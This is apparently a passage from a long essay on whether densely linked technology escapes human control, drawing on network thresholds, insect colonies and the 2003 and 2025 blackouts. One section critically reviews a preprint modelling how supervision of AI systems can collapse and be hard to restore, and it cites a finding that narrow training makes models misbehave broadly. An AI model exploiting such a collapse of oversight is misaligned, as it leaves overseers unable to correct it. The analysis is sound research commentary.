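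If each case causes R further cases on average, the average cascade totals 2 cases when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When R reaches 1, this average has no limit, and in practice the spread continues until it runs out of new nodes or somebody intervenes. The steep rise just below 1 matters to anyone in charge because an increase in R from 0.9 to 0.99 is barely noticeable in any single case but makes the average cascade ten times as large.

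When R is above 1, a large outbreak is possible but not certain. If the number of further cases varies randomly in the same way as the number of roads per village, the equation for the giant component also gives the chance that one case starts a large outbreak. That chance is about 18 per cent when R is 1.1 and 80 per cent when R is 2. Several harmless incidents in a row are therefore poor evidence that R is below 1.

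Dense links raise R because each case has more neighbours to infect, but R also depends on how likely each contact is to pass on the infection. If each infected person meets 20 people and infects each with a probability of 6 per cent, they cause 1.2 further cases on average, so R is 1.2. If masks reduce the probability to 4 per cent, R falls to 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one case ends after an average of five cases in total, even though everyone still meets as many people as before. Beyond the threshold, spread no longer dies out by itself, but people can bring R back down without dismantling the network.

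People trying to stop a spreading process must act in time, and R does not measure how fast it spreads. A disease that takes a week to pass from one person to the next leaves a health ministry several days to meet and decide. Automatic sell orders that set each other off within a second leave a stock exchange almost no time, even if R is the same. Arguments about thresholds often overlook speed as a separate reason for losing control.

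### Hysteresis

All the thresholds so far could work in both directions, at least in principle. For hysteresis, where undoing a cause does not undo its effect, the standard illustration is the equation

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Let x measure how far a city is built around the car, from −1 where people walk to the shops to +1 where they drive. Let r be outside pressure towards driving, such as a fuel subsidy. The term x represents feedback, since car parks attract drivers, who then demand more car parks, and the term −x³ keeps x within bounds.

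When r is 0, the city can stay at −1 or at +1. Suppose it starts at −1 and the government gradually raises r. At r = 0.3 the city has moved only to about −0.79, and the subsidy seems almost harmless. At about 0.385 the walking city stops being a possible resting state, and x rises to about 1.15. The government then abolishes the subsidy, which returns r to 0, but x settles at 1 instead of −1, so the shops stay by the motorway even though fuel costs what it did at the beginning.

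Here people cannot go back the way they had expected, but they can go back another way. If the government makes driving so expensive that r falls below −0.385, the city returns to walking. The change is permanent only if nobody can push r that low, so hysteresis makes reversal harder than prevention but does not by itself rule it out.

The jump also need not come as a surprise. After a small disturbance, such as a week of roadworks, the walking city returns to normal at a rate of 2 when r is 0, about 0.86 when r is 0.3 and 0.19 when r is 0.38. A government that measured these recoveries could detect the slowdown well before the jump, unless day-to-day variation in city life hid it.

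Mathematicians use this equation because it is about the simplest one with two stable states, and nobody derived it from traffic data. A claim that a technology shows hysteresis needs evidence that two different arrangements can both last under the same conditions. The technology's quick arrival and continued presence are not enough to show this.

### Controllability

In 2011, Liu, Barabási and the control engineer Jean-Jacques Slotine asked how many nodes an outside controller must act on to control a whole network. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* calls a system controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. A driver node is one that must receive its own signal from the controller.

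A head office that can send only one instruction to all four of its shops can make them all busier or all quieter, but it can't make one busier and another quieter. The mathematical rule for such cases is to find the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Each link in this set passes control on to one further node. The nodes where no link in the set ends are called driver nodes and need signals of their own. There is always at least one. In this example, all four links start at the head office, so the set contains only one link, and four of the five nodes are driver nodes.

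Suppose the first shop also passes orders to the second, the second to the third and the third to the fourth. The set can then contain four links in a chain, and the only driver node is the head office. Its signals reach the shops after different numbers of steps, so it can put each shop in a different state by varying the signals over time. The three extra links have reduced the number of driver nodes from four to one.

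*Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) summarises the general finding that dense networks with evenly distributed links can be controlled through few driver nodes, while sparse and uneven networks need many. The driver nodes tend not to be the hubs. If the finding is right, it contradicts the premise that dense links take control away.

But the finding depends on what a node does when nothing acts on it. In the 2011 model, it stays as it is forever. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, objected that real nodes rarely do. Animals die, molecules decay, and nerve cells return to rest. Mathematically, this tendency is a link from a node to itself, and together these links cover the whole network. The formula then gives one driver signal for any network, dense or sparse, though the signal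 may have to enter at many nodes. Cowan and colleagues called the conclusion that a power grid or a food web is easy to control "neither reasonable nor practical" and took it as a reason to doubt the method.

Their objection also shows why nobody should simply combine this result with May's: the two describe different networks. Every part in May's model returns to normal on its own, and the system could not be stable otherwise. The nodes in the 2011 model have no such tendency unless somebody adds it.

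Another objection is that controlling a network can take many more driver nodes than the formal test requires. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, simulated random networks that pass the test with a single driver node and tried to steer them. Their attempts always failed with few driver nodes. In networks with ten links per node, the success rate jumped from zero to nearly one once they drove about 20 per cent of the nodes, and the choice of nodes hardly mattered. Greater numerical precision helped little.

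Sun and Motter also found out why such a network is so hard to control. When they controlled 15 per cent of the nodes in a network of a hundred, moving the system by a hundredth of a unit took it along a path about 100,000 units long. A car has the same difficulty on a small scale, since it can't move sideways and has to go back and forth to get closer to the kerb. At the network's ratio, the car would have to travel a hundred kilometres to move one centimetre sideways.

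Other researchers measured the difficulty as control energy, meaning the total strength of the signals over time, not electricity use. According to *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015), a small set of driver nodes may be enough in theory, but the energy needed is "often unbearable". *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) treats this as a trade-off between energy and the number of nodes a controller acts on. In *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015), the maximum energy a controller might need falls exponentially as the number of driver nodes rises. *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (2015) examines which networks need energy that grows without limit as they get larger, which would make them impossible to control in practice.

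These results do contain a threshold for control, which concerns how many people control the system. They are evidence against a single planner being able to run an economy from a few offices, but much weaker evidence against control by millions of people who each look after their own part, provided that those people want compatible things.

Switching something off takes far less than controlling it fully, as with the caretaker's heater. The head office that can't direct its shops separately can still tell all of them to close.

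### The missing premise

So none of these quantities marks a point beyond which nobody can stop a system. To reach that conclusion, the superorganism argument needs the further premise that crossing the threshold makes every remaining way of stopping the system, or of bringing it back across the threshold, more harmful than people can bear. If stopping the system was already unbearable before the crossing, or if the harm from stopping it just rises steadily with the number of links, the threshold doesn't explain the loss of control.

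The interdependent networks come closest to satisfying this premise. Suppose a government closes stations at random in a pair of networks with four links per node. After it has closed 30 per cent, about 56 per cent of the system still works, but at 40 per cent everything stops. The damage from further closures jumps at a point that we can calculate, and people who depend on the networks have good reason to resist. But governments usually choose which power stations to close. They can pick the ones that matter least, and they can first give the others a second source of control signals. The premise would hold only if nobody could reduce the dependence beforehand, and the mathematics does not account for how long people have to prepare.

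The premise needs different evidence for the other thresholds. For something that spreads, the question is whether any response can bring R below 1 before the damage is done. For a system with hysteresis, it is whether the government can push far enough in the other direction to reverse the change. The answers depend on budgets, laws and reaction times, so they have to come from studying particular systems.

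### A claimed threshold for supervision

In *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, a preprint dated November 2026, Li and Lu claim to have found a threshold for controllability. They argue that an AI system can become more capable without becoming more controllable, and that supervision can collapse suddenly and be hard to restore.

In this model, the supervisory apparatus is called a gate. The gate must distinguish as many kinds of behaviour as the system shows, a requirement taken from Ashby. Both are measured in bits, so a system with 1,024 kinds of behaviour needs a gate of 10 bits. The gate decays as staff leave and standards drift, and spending rebuilds it. The quantity ρ* is the upkeep the gate needs divided by the upkeep it gets. When ρ* rises above 1, the gate falls behind. The crucial assumption is that a gate that has fallen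 behind decays faster than before.

Suppose a 10-bit gate loses 10 per cent of its capacity each year. Adding a little over 1 bit a year will keep it working. If the decay rate doubles once the gate falls behind, restoring it takes more than 2 bits a year. An organisation that can add only 1.5 bits a year can therefore maintain a working gate but can't repair a broken one. This is hysteresis, as in the city with the motorway shops.

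The hysteresis comes from the assumption of extra decay. Without it, maintaining and restoring the gate would require the same spending. Li and Lu support the assumption by citing a finding that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in many others. But that finding concerns the behaviour of models and is not evidence that inspectors get worse at their work once they fall behind.

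Their data on inspectors fit the theory poorly. Trials of peer review suggest that one reviewer catches roughly a quarter of the errors, so they calculate that catching 95 per cent takes 8 to 13 independent reviewers. They counted about 1.3 reviewers per change in four large open-source software projects, and from this they estimate that ρ* is between about 4.5 and 9.8. By their criterion the gate must collapse whenever ρ* exceeds 1, but these projects still review code. Either the estimate does not measure ρ*, or the criterion is wrong.

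Li and Lu deserve credit for listing the observations that would refute their claims, but they report one of these themselves. Their formula for how large a task a given budget can supervise assumes that costs rise with the logarithm of the task's size, and fails if they don't. In their own supplement, measured audit costs rise faster, as a power of size. Another of their conditions is too lenient. If a gate collapsed without hysteresis, they could say that the extra decay was too weak and keep the theory.

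The half of the paper about capability has more successful tests, but one is nearly circular. Li and Lu simulated units that switch on with probability 1 − exp(−gm), where m is the share already on and g is the strength of the feedback, and confirmed that m settles where m = 1 − exp(−gm). This result follows almost directly from the rule they programmed in. The equation is the same as the one for the giant component, with different letters.

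Even a successful version would not be the threshold that the superorganism argument needs. Li and Lu define controllability as permission, the ability to allow or refuse, and say that moving a system into a chosen state is a different problem. The formula for ρ* does not include link density, and the model does not represent people who depend on the system and would suffer if the gate closed. Li and Lu also say that none of their claims has yet passed a test on a real system, and they label their main figure "conceptual, not empirical".

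The idea that overworked supervisors get worse at supervising is still plausible, and would matter a great deal if true. Inspectors with a growing backlog may cut corners, and the best of them may leave. An organisation could find out whether this happens, and whether extra staff fix it, by recording its output, its inspections and the errors its inspectors missed.

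## Insect colonies: a superorganism with a point of no return

The network models do not show whether any real group has ever passed a point of no return. Biologists have claimed that ants, honeybees and several of their relatives have. If they are right, at least one kind of superorganism cannot separate back into independent individuals, and its history may suggest what to look for in technology.

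### A caste for life

Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, trace the word "superorganism" to Herbert Spencer, who used it in the nineteenth century to argue that human societies resemble organisms. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler made the comparison more precise and applied it to insects, arguing in 1911 that an ant colony is literally an organism. Most cells in an animal's body keep it alive, while only the egg and sperm cells pass on its genes. Wheeler saw the same division between a colony's workers and its queen.

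Biologists now call such colonies obligately eusocial. In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2026) define these as colonies in which an insect's caste is fixed early in its development and no worker can later leave to found a colony. Ants, honeybees, stingless bees, bumblebees, yellowjacket wasps and the higher termites meet this definition. Paper wasps and naked mole rats don't, because a helper may still become a breeder when the dominant female dies.

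The idea of a point of no return goes back to Edward O. Wilson in the early 1970s. In 2005 he and Bert Hölldobler placed it at the first appearance of a worker caste with a distinct body. Boomsma and Gawne agree, and report that no lineage in which every member belongs to a fixed caste has returned to its ancestors' way of life. Some species have since lost a caste, but usually by becoming parasites. Cuckoo bumblebees, for example, have no workers and lay their eggs in the nests of other bumblebees, so they still depend on their hosts' workers.

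Boomsma and Gawne also make irreversibility part of their definition of a major evolutionary transition. That doesn't make their claim true by definition, because they have another way to recognise such a transition. A biologist can see whether queens and workers have different bodies without knowing whether any of their descendants went back to living alone.

A superorganism in Wheeler's sense need not be harmonious. Honeybee workers kill their brothers, and bumblebee workers may kill their queen late in the season, when they gain more from her death than from keeping her. Despite these conflicts, the workers still cannot live as their solitary ancestors did. If technology forms a superorganism, it would not need a common purpose either, since rival firms and hostile governments can depend on each other completely.

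### Bees that went back

The evidence on whether insect colonies can revert to solitary life comes from evolutionary family trees, which show where social life disappeared and where it lasted. Sweat bees provide the clearest cases of reversal. About 800 of their roughly 4,500 species are eusocial, according to *The Significance of Genetic Relatedness and Nest Sharing* (2025), a study of one sweat bee species. Chenoweth, Tierney and colleagues (2007), in *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions*, cite an older reconstruction with three origins of social life and as many as twelve losses. Jones, Rubin and colleagues (2023), in *Convergent and complementary selection shaped gains and losses of eusociality*, give two origins and a dozen losses. On either count, sweat bees have lost social life far more often than they have evolved it.

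They can do this because their workers have lost very little. A typical nest has two to twelve workers, and every adult female can mate and reproduce if there is no queen. Some species have both social and solitary populations. *Limited social plasticity in the socially polymorphic sweat bee Lasioglossum calceatum* describes one where this probably depends on the length of the season. A female needs a long summer to raise a first brood of workers and then a second brood with their help. Where the summer is too short, her daughters mate, hibernate and start nests of their own.

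Orchid bees once seemed to be a counterexample to the point of no return. They belong to the same group as honeybees, stingless bees and bumblebees, but they live alone or in loose communities. Cardinal and Danforth (2011), in *The Antiquity and Evolutionary History of Social Behavior in Bees*, concluded that the common ancestor of the whole group was eusocial and that orchid bees had lost the trait. Biologists now think that orchid bees branched off first. *Nest founding by mixed kin groups in communally nesting orchid bees* (2025) explains that this suggests eusociality arose once, in the other three groups, after orchid bees had separated from them, so orchid bees would never have had the trait. The revision supports the case for a point of no return, but that case depends heavily on getting the family tree right.

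A more serious difficulty is that a lineage may stay social for a very long time even though its members could leave. Allodapine bees have been social for more than 40 million years. Their colonies rarely contain more than ten females, and in almost every species all the females can nest alone. Yet Chenoweth and colleagues found no species that had returned to solitary life.

They explain this by how the bees raise their young. A sweat bee seals each egg in a cell with all the food it will need, so the young have some protection while their mother is away. Allodapine larvae lie in an open tunnel, where predators can reach them whenever a lone mother goes out to feed. Ants also keep their young in the open. In many ant species a new queen raises her first brood by herself, and some ants have lost the queen caste, so that all their females can reproduce. Yet none of these species has become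 solitary. Boomsma and Gawne count lost castes as reductions, not reversals. That may be fair, but it makes it less clear that fixed castes keep these ants living in colonies.

Chenoweth and colleagues also complain that nobody has stated the point of no return in a way that observations could refute. As a test, they propose that some species should return to solitary life, even after evolving specialised castes, if nothing in their surroundings prevents it. Some support comes from thrips and aphids, a few of which have lost their soldiers. But a soldier caste is not quite the kind of caste Boomsma and Gawne mean, because other members of such a colony may still be able to breed and leave.

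So the absence of reversals is weaker evidence of a point of no return than it looks, because we would also expect none if leaving were possible but never advantageous. Likewise, a society that has kept a technology for a century may be unable to give it up, or may never have had an advantage in doing so. To tell which is true, we need to know what its members could do without the technology.

### How leaving becomes fatal

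The best argument for irreversibility in ants and honeybees is that biologists can explain how it comes about:

1. Individuals that can live alone form a group because they do better in it.
2. Some of their old abilities no longer matter there, so mutations that damage those abilities do no harm and accumulate.
3. New traits spread that are useful in the group but a handicap outside it.
4. An individual that leaves now does worse than its solitary ancestors did, and eventually it cannot survive or reproduce at all.

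Jones and colleagues found evidence of the second step in sweat bees, but in the opposite direction. They compared social species with species from six lineages that had returned to solitary life. In the solitary species, natural selection had relaxed on 443 genes, meaning it no longer preserved them as strictly. Solitary bees don't need all the traits used in social life, and by the same logic, workers that never found a nest don't need all the traits used in founding one.

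John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, whose 1995 book made "major transitions" a standard topic in biology, called the result contingent irreversibility. They meant that parts of a larger whole may lose their independence for reasons that have little to do with why they joined. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They have lost most of their genes or passed them to the cell nucleus, so they could no longer live on their own even if it would benefit them.

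*Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (Libby and Ratcliff, 2014) describes the third step as a ratchet, a device that turns in only one direction. The paper is about the origin of bodies with many cells, where the same problem arises. Single cells form clusters easily and might be expected to leave them just as easily, but cells in a cluster may acquire traits that help the group and harm a cell living alone. In yeast, one such trait is programmed cell death. A cluster can reproduce by splitting in two when a few well-placed cells die, but a lone cell that kills itself can no longer reproduce.

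Libby, Conlin and colleagues simulated this idea in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (2016). The simulated cells live either alone or in groups, and conditions alternate between favouring one and the other. A cell's fitness determines how likely it is to reproduce. When conditions favour living alone, a single cell starts with a fitness of 1 and a group cell with 0.9, so a cell that leaves its group gains 0.1.

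Suppose a mutation arises while conditions favour groups, and adds 0.03, about the average in the simulation, to the fitness of a group cell. When conditions change, the group cell keeps a fifth of this benefit, or 0.006. If the same cell left the group, the mutation would lower its fitness by the full 0.03. The gain from leaving therefore falls by 0.036, from 0.1 to 0.064. A second such mutation reduces it to 0.028, and a third to −0.008. From then on, a cell that leaves loses fitness even in the conditions that used to favour leaving.

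This is a threshold, but crossing it requires no sudden event. The third mutation is no larger than the first, but it turns an advantage into a disadvantage. In the simulations, the longer conditions had favoured groups, the longer single cells took to dominate the population after conditions changed. In the more extreme version, where leaving the group eventually stops being beneficial, group cells sometimes survived until the end of the simulation, 300 rounds later.

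The ratchet does not always work quickly enough to matter. When Libby and colleagues raised the initial gain for leaving the group from 0.1 to 0.5, the ratchet made no visible difference in the time they simulated. They also modelled another ratchet, in which mutations make the switch back to single life rarer instead of less rewarding. Each ratchet creates conditions that favour the other.

### Many colonies and one technosphere

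Ant colonies don't merely hold together. They repair their nests, defend themselves and replace lost workers, and natural selection explains why. Twyman and Gardner describe its effect with an equation:

Δp = Cov(w, p)

Here p is a colony's genetic score for some trait, w is its expected number of successors relative to the average, and Δp is the change in the average score from one generation to the next. Cov, the covariance, measures whether colonies with a higher p also tend to have a higher w. Only queens reproduce in this model, so selection acts entirely between colonies.

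Suppose only one of two colonies has a gene for stronger nests, so p is 1 for that colony and 0 for the other. If the colony with the gene leaves an average of 1.5 successors (w = 1.5) and the other leaves 0.5, the covariance between w and p is 0.25, and the average p rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If there is only one colony, neither w nor p can vary, so the covariance is zero and selection changes nothing, however badly the colony protects itself.

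There is only one technosphere, so selection between technospheres can't have given it defences against people who try to stop it. In the early 1980s the biologists W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins made the same objection to the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock's idea that life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. The Earth has not competed with other living planets or left offspring, so natural selection could not have made it good at regulating itself.

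There used to be many separate societies, and those with better farming and weapons often displaced their neighbours. Such competition may help to explain why governments hesitate to give up a useful technology while their rivals keep it. But it selects countries, which are parts of the technosphere, and what helps a country against its rivals may damage the whole, just as a tumour's cells can multiply at the expense of the body.

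The single-population objection is strong against the idea that the technosphere has features whose function is to keep it going, but it doesn't weaken the idea that people have become dependent on the technosphere. In the model by Libby and colleagues, cells grow more dependent on their group even though selection acts on individual cells and the simulation doesn't record which group each cell belongs to. The objection therefore rules out the most dramatic version of the superorganism argument, but the argument needs only the claim about dependence.

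### Lost skills and missing storerooms

Technology also has ratchets. Once lorries deliver every morning, a shopkeeper no longer needs a storeroom and can use the space to sell more. She earns more while the lorries run, but a week without them becomes much worse. If every shopkeeper does the same, the city loses its food reserves, although nobody decided that it should. Meanwhile, the people who knew how to supply a city by horse and cart retire, and nobody replaces them. The missing storerooms make giving up lorries more harmful, and the lost skills make it harder, much like the two ratchets in the simulation.

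Eight billion people also could not all go back to gathering food, because the land would not support them. This is the sound part of Haff's population estimate. Sweat bees do not face this obstacle. When a lineage gives up social life, each female digs a burrow and collects her own pollen.

But the comparison with ants fails because people can relearn the skills they have lost. An ant worker is limited by her body, and nothing she does as an adult will make her a queen. A person who has never grown food can learn to do it in a few seasons, and books preserve skills that nobody practises any more. People are closer to sweat bees in this respect, since they all keep the general abilities they would need to live differently. Julian Huxley complained in 1930 that the lessons writers drew for human society from ants, bees and termites were almost always false.

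Relearning has limits. Thomas Thwaites made the parts of a toaster himself, but the finished toaster failed almost at once, which suggests that people can recover a single skill much sooner than a whole network of them. People also need a supply of food while they relearn. Even so, a loss that people can reverse in twenty years is very different from one that ants have not reversed in more than 65 million years.

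People can also deliberately act on their society as a whole. No ant can notice that her colony has become too dependent on something and arrange an alternative. A government can, for example by paying shops to keep a month's supply of food in reserve. It may well not do so, because reserves cost money every year and most years nobody needs them, but this failure to use control doesn't prove that control has gone.

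The number of links also doesn't explain where the biological threshold lies. Jones and colleagues mention a sweat bee, *Lasioglossum marginatum*, whose colonies can have as many as 400 workers. That many bees have far more opportunities to interact than a dozen do, yet sweat bee workers can still mate and breed. Boomsma and Gawne infer that the first colonies to cross the point of no return were small and lasted only a year. The change was that their workers could no longer do without the colony.

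If technology has a similar threshold, counting its connections will not reveal it. Two cities could have the same number of roads, lorries and suppliers, yet one could manage for a month without deliveries while the other ran out of food within days. To tell them apart, someone would have to find out how much food each had stored and how long its residents would need to arrange another supply.

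## Power grids: dense links that end in collapse

In the model of interdependent networks, a system survives heavy damage and then fails completely after slightly more. Power grids are the obvious real example to check. A grid joins hundreds of power stations to millions of customers, and supply has to match demand every second. Engineers can run each part without much trouble, yet whole regions have lost power within minutes. Official investigators have reconstructed two of these blackouts in detail.

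### An hour in Ohio, then six minutes

Suppose two power lines supply a city, and each can safely carry 100 megawatts. If each carries 60 and one fails, the other has to carry 120, so it overheats and fails too. Grid operators guard against this with the N-1 criterion, which requires the system to keep working after losing any one component. In this example, they would load each line with no more than 50 megawatts.

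On 14 August 2003 an electricity company in Ohio, FirstEnergy, stopped meeting this standard without noticing. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the company's computers began to fail at 14:14, which left its control room without working alarms. A generating unit at Eastlake, near Cleveland, had also shut down that afternoon. Shortly after 15:05 the company lost the first of three major lines, which sagged into trees it had not trimmed. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines, and at 15:39 the smaller ones began to fail as well.

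At 16:05:57 the major line from Sammis to Star also disconnected, and the failures soon spread beyond Ohio. Lines and power stations in Michigan disconnected at 16:10:36. About two seconds later Ohio separated from Pennsylvania, and by 16:10:45 the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:12 the Northeast had broken into several electrical islands, most of them dark. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

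For about an hour, the operators could have relieved the lines by cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron, but they didn't know that they needed to. After 16:05:57 they had hardly any time to act. The ministers who led the task force wrote that the blackout "could have been prevented", and OGJ's *Task force* (2004) lists the causes as operator error, poor line maintenance and a local shortage of reactive power, which helps to control voltage. The grid's links explain why these ordinary failings blacked out New York as well as Cleveland.

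### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 gave people much less time and is harder to blame on one company. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

Reactive power is power in a grid that moves back and forth without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it absorbs, so the voltage rises. In the half hour before the blackout, power flows across Europe twice began to oscillate. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and switching on extra lines, as their protocol required. But this spread less current over more lines, and the voltage in Spain rose, though it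 stayed within the permitted range.

At 12:32 several large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in total, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated. A plant that halved its output therefore also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high. The rest happened quickly:

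- 12:32:57: a transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts of generation.
- 12:33:16: plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 megawatts.
- 12:33:17 to 12:33:18: plants in five provinces disconnect, with 928 megawatts.
- 12:33:19: Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid.
- 12:33:21: the alternating-current lines to France disconnect.
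- 12:33:24: the last link to France stops carrying power, and the Iberian grid is dead.

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage for the others. Spain also allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, against 420 elsewhere in Europe, while some generators had to stay connected only up to 435, which left little margin. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records that the voltage on the grid side was only 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer near Granada switched itself off.

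The operators had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have helped. About 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch on the rest by hand, and 19 seconds passed between the first and second disconnections in the list. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), which reprints part of the panel's report, adds that the voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for only 16 seconds. The operators' incident classification counts high voltage as a violation only after it has lasted more than 30 seconds.

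The automatic defences were fast enough but had the wrong response. They were designed to cut off customers when the grid's frequency drops, which is the right remedy for a shortage of generation. They did so, but cutting off customers does not cure excessive voltage and may even make it worse by leaving the lines more lightly loaded. This is the lack of requisite variety that Haff blamed for the loss of control over technology, although in this case engineers can identify the missing response and supply it. The panel recommends automatic switching for the reactors and voltage control by the solar and wind plants.

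The blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). But UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers, points out that renewable plants could have helped to hold the voltage down if they had been required to. Some conventional power stations had this duty but performed it badly. The panel also simulated a grid with much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, and found that it would still have fallen out of step. So this case fits the argument's first premise, since the parts were manageable and the trouble came from how they interacted.

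The operators' share of the blame is less clear. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that the circumstances had "far exceeded" the N-1 criterion, though it had an interest in saying so. UKERC thinks the conditions were challenging but should have been manageable. It also notes that Red Eléctrica had asked for better voltage control from renewables before the blackout and was still waiting for the regulator's approval, which suggests that the weakness and a remedy were already known.

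### Starting a grid from nothing

A large power station needs electricity before it can produce any, because its pumps, its control systems and the electromagnets in most generators run on it. After a total blackout, operators must either bring in power from outside or use "black-start" plants, which can start without it. At a hydroelectric plant, for example, a battery or a small diesel engine can power the controls and open the water gates.

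The black-start plant then sends voltage along a line to other power stations so that they can start too. Operators reconnect customers in small groups, because a sudden large demand would stop the few generators that are running. They gradually enlarge this electrical island and have to synchronize it with any other island before joining the two.

Spain used both methods. Its first substation had power again at 12:43, about ten minutes after the collapse, through a line from France, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). Power from Morocco followed at 13:04. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain also had eight black-start islands by 15:30. But attempts to restart from within failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other regions, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones.

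Portugal had two black-start plants, and ENTSO-E (2025) reports that both failed at first. They succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, and a line from Spain sped up restoration from 18:36. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's around 04:00. By 07:00 Red Eléctrica was meeting 99.95 per cent of demand.

Power Magazine mentions two obstacles that a diagram of the grid would not show. Telephone systems failed at power stations and local distribution companies, but kept working at the national operators. Solar plants that nobody could control also made the small islands unstable. The panel wants the key companies to be able to communicate for at least 24 hours without the grid or the public telephone network.

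### How well the network model fits

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with Italy's September 2003 blackout, which they attributed to failures passing back and forth between power stations and their communication network. The European grid operators' inquiry concluded instead that a line in Switzerland touched a tree and disconnected, its current overloaded other lines, and Italy lost its connections to its neighbours.

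The loop between electricity and computers did not drive the other two blackouts either. FirstEnergy's computers failed while they still had power. In Spain, the cascade spread through voltage changes on a single grid and was over in seconds. The two networks did depend on each other when people tried to restart the grid, a stage the model leaves out.

The Iberian grid collapsed as abruptly as the model suggests, but after a much smaller proportional loss. With four links per node, the model fails after losing 39 per cent of its nodes. Spain had lost about 2,500 megawatts of generation when its grid began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Digital Substation reports that 25,638 megawatts of demand then went unserved in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, so the initial loss was equal to about 8 per cent of the unserved demand. The same grid could probably have survived this loss on a day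 with better voltage control, so the threshold for collapse cannot be predicted from the links alone.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack tested this point in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010). They simulated failures and attacks in 40 areas of the eastern United States grid and compared measures based only on the pattern of links with the size of the blackout in a model of how current flows. The two were only mildly correlated, and they identified different attacks as the most damaging. The example of the two lines shows why. After the first line fails, a map shows little harm because the city is still connected, even though the second line is about to burn out.

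The effect can also reverse. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), by Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, compared the abstract model with simulations of a power grid that uses its communication network to respond to failures. In all but the most extreme version, tighter coupling between the two networks made the grid less vulnerable. This result comes from simulation, but it agrees with the panel's advice on shunt reactors. Automatic switching would make the reactors depend on sensors and control systems, which can fail, but it would also let them respond within those 19 seconds.

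Automatic devices cut the lines to France when Spain's grid fell out of sync, and the blackout hardly affected the rest of Europe. Minutes later, lines across the same border supplied the first power for the restart. Whether a link spreads trouble or brings help depends partly on whether people can cut and restore it at the right moments.

### The fragile world hypothesis

Power grids suggest a rival to the superorganism argument, which is that dense links make a civilisation too easy to stop. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* argues that if technological development continues indefinitely, the chance of a shock big enough to cause complete collapse approaches certainty. Manheim builds on Nick Bostrom's comparison of inventing to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim thinks harmless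 technologies may be enough to cause collapse, because they build on one another until too much depends on all of them working.

He starts from a simple formula. If something needs N systems, and system i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − Π(1 − Fᵢ)

where Π means that we multiply the terms for all the systems together. With fifty systems that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5 per cent. With five hundred it is over 99 per cent. An old family farm needed little more than the family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern one may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers.

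The formula is correct, but it gives no reason to expect failure rates to stay the same as systems multiply. If each of the fifty systems has an independent, equally reliable backup, the chance that a system and its backup both fail is 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one such failure among the fifty is then about 0.5 per cent, down from 39.5 per cent without backups. The formula also measures the chance that at least one system fails, whereas a collapse requires many to fail at once. For fifty independent systems, that chance is practically zero. Manheim recognises this, and says that complete collapse depends on failures becoming more correlated or larger. One of his examples is a factory in Japan that closed after the 2011 tsunami. Carmakers had tried to spread their risks, but then found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it.

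The hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and Manheim says that it fails if any of them is false:

1. In at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, new technology keeps favouring efficiency over resilience.
2. Economic growth does not make resources so abundant that resilience becomes easy to afford.
3. Weaknesses remain hard to find, so that some failures come as a surprise.

He offers a counterexample to his own argument. Computers break down all the time, but computer networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to tolerate faults. He replies that such designs protect only against the faults that engineers expected. The Iberian defence plans are a good example, since they handled low frequency but could do nothing about high voltage. The blackout fits the third assumption less well, because Red Eléctrica had already noticed the gap in voltage control.

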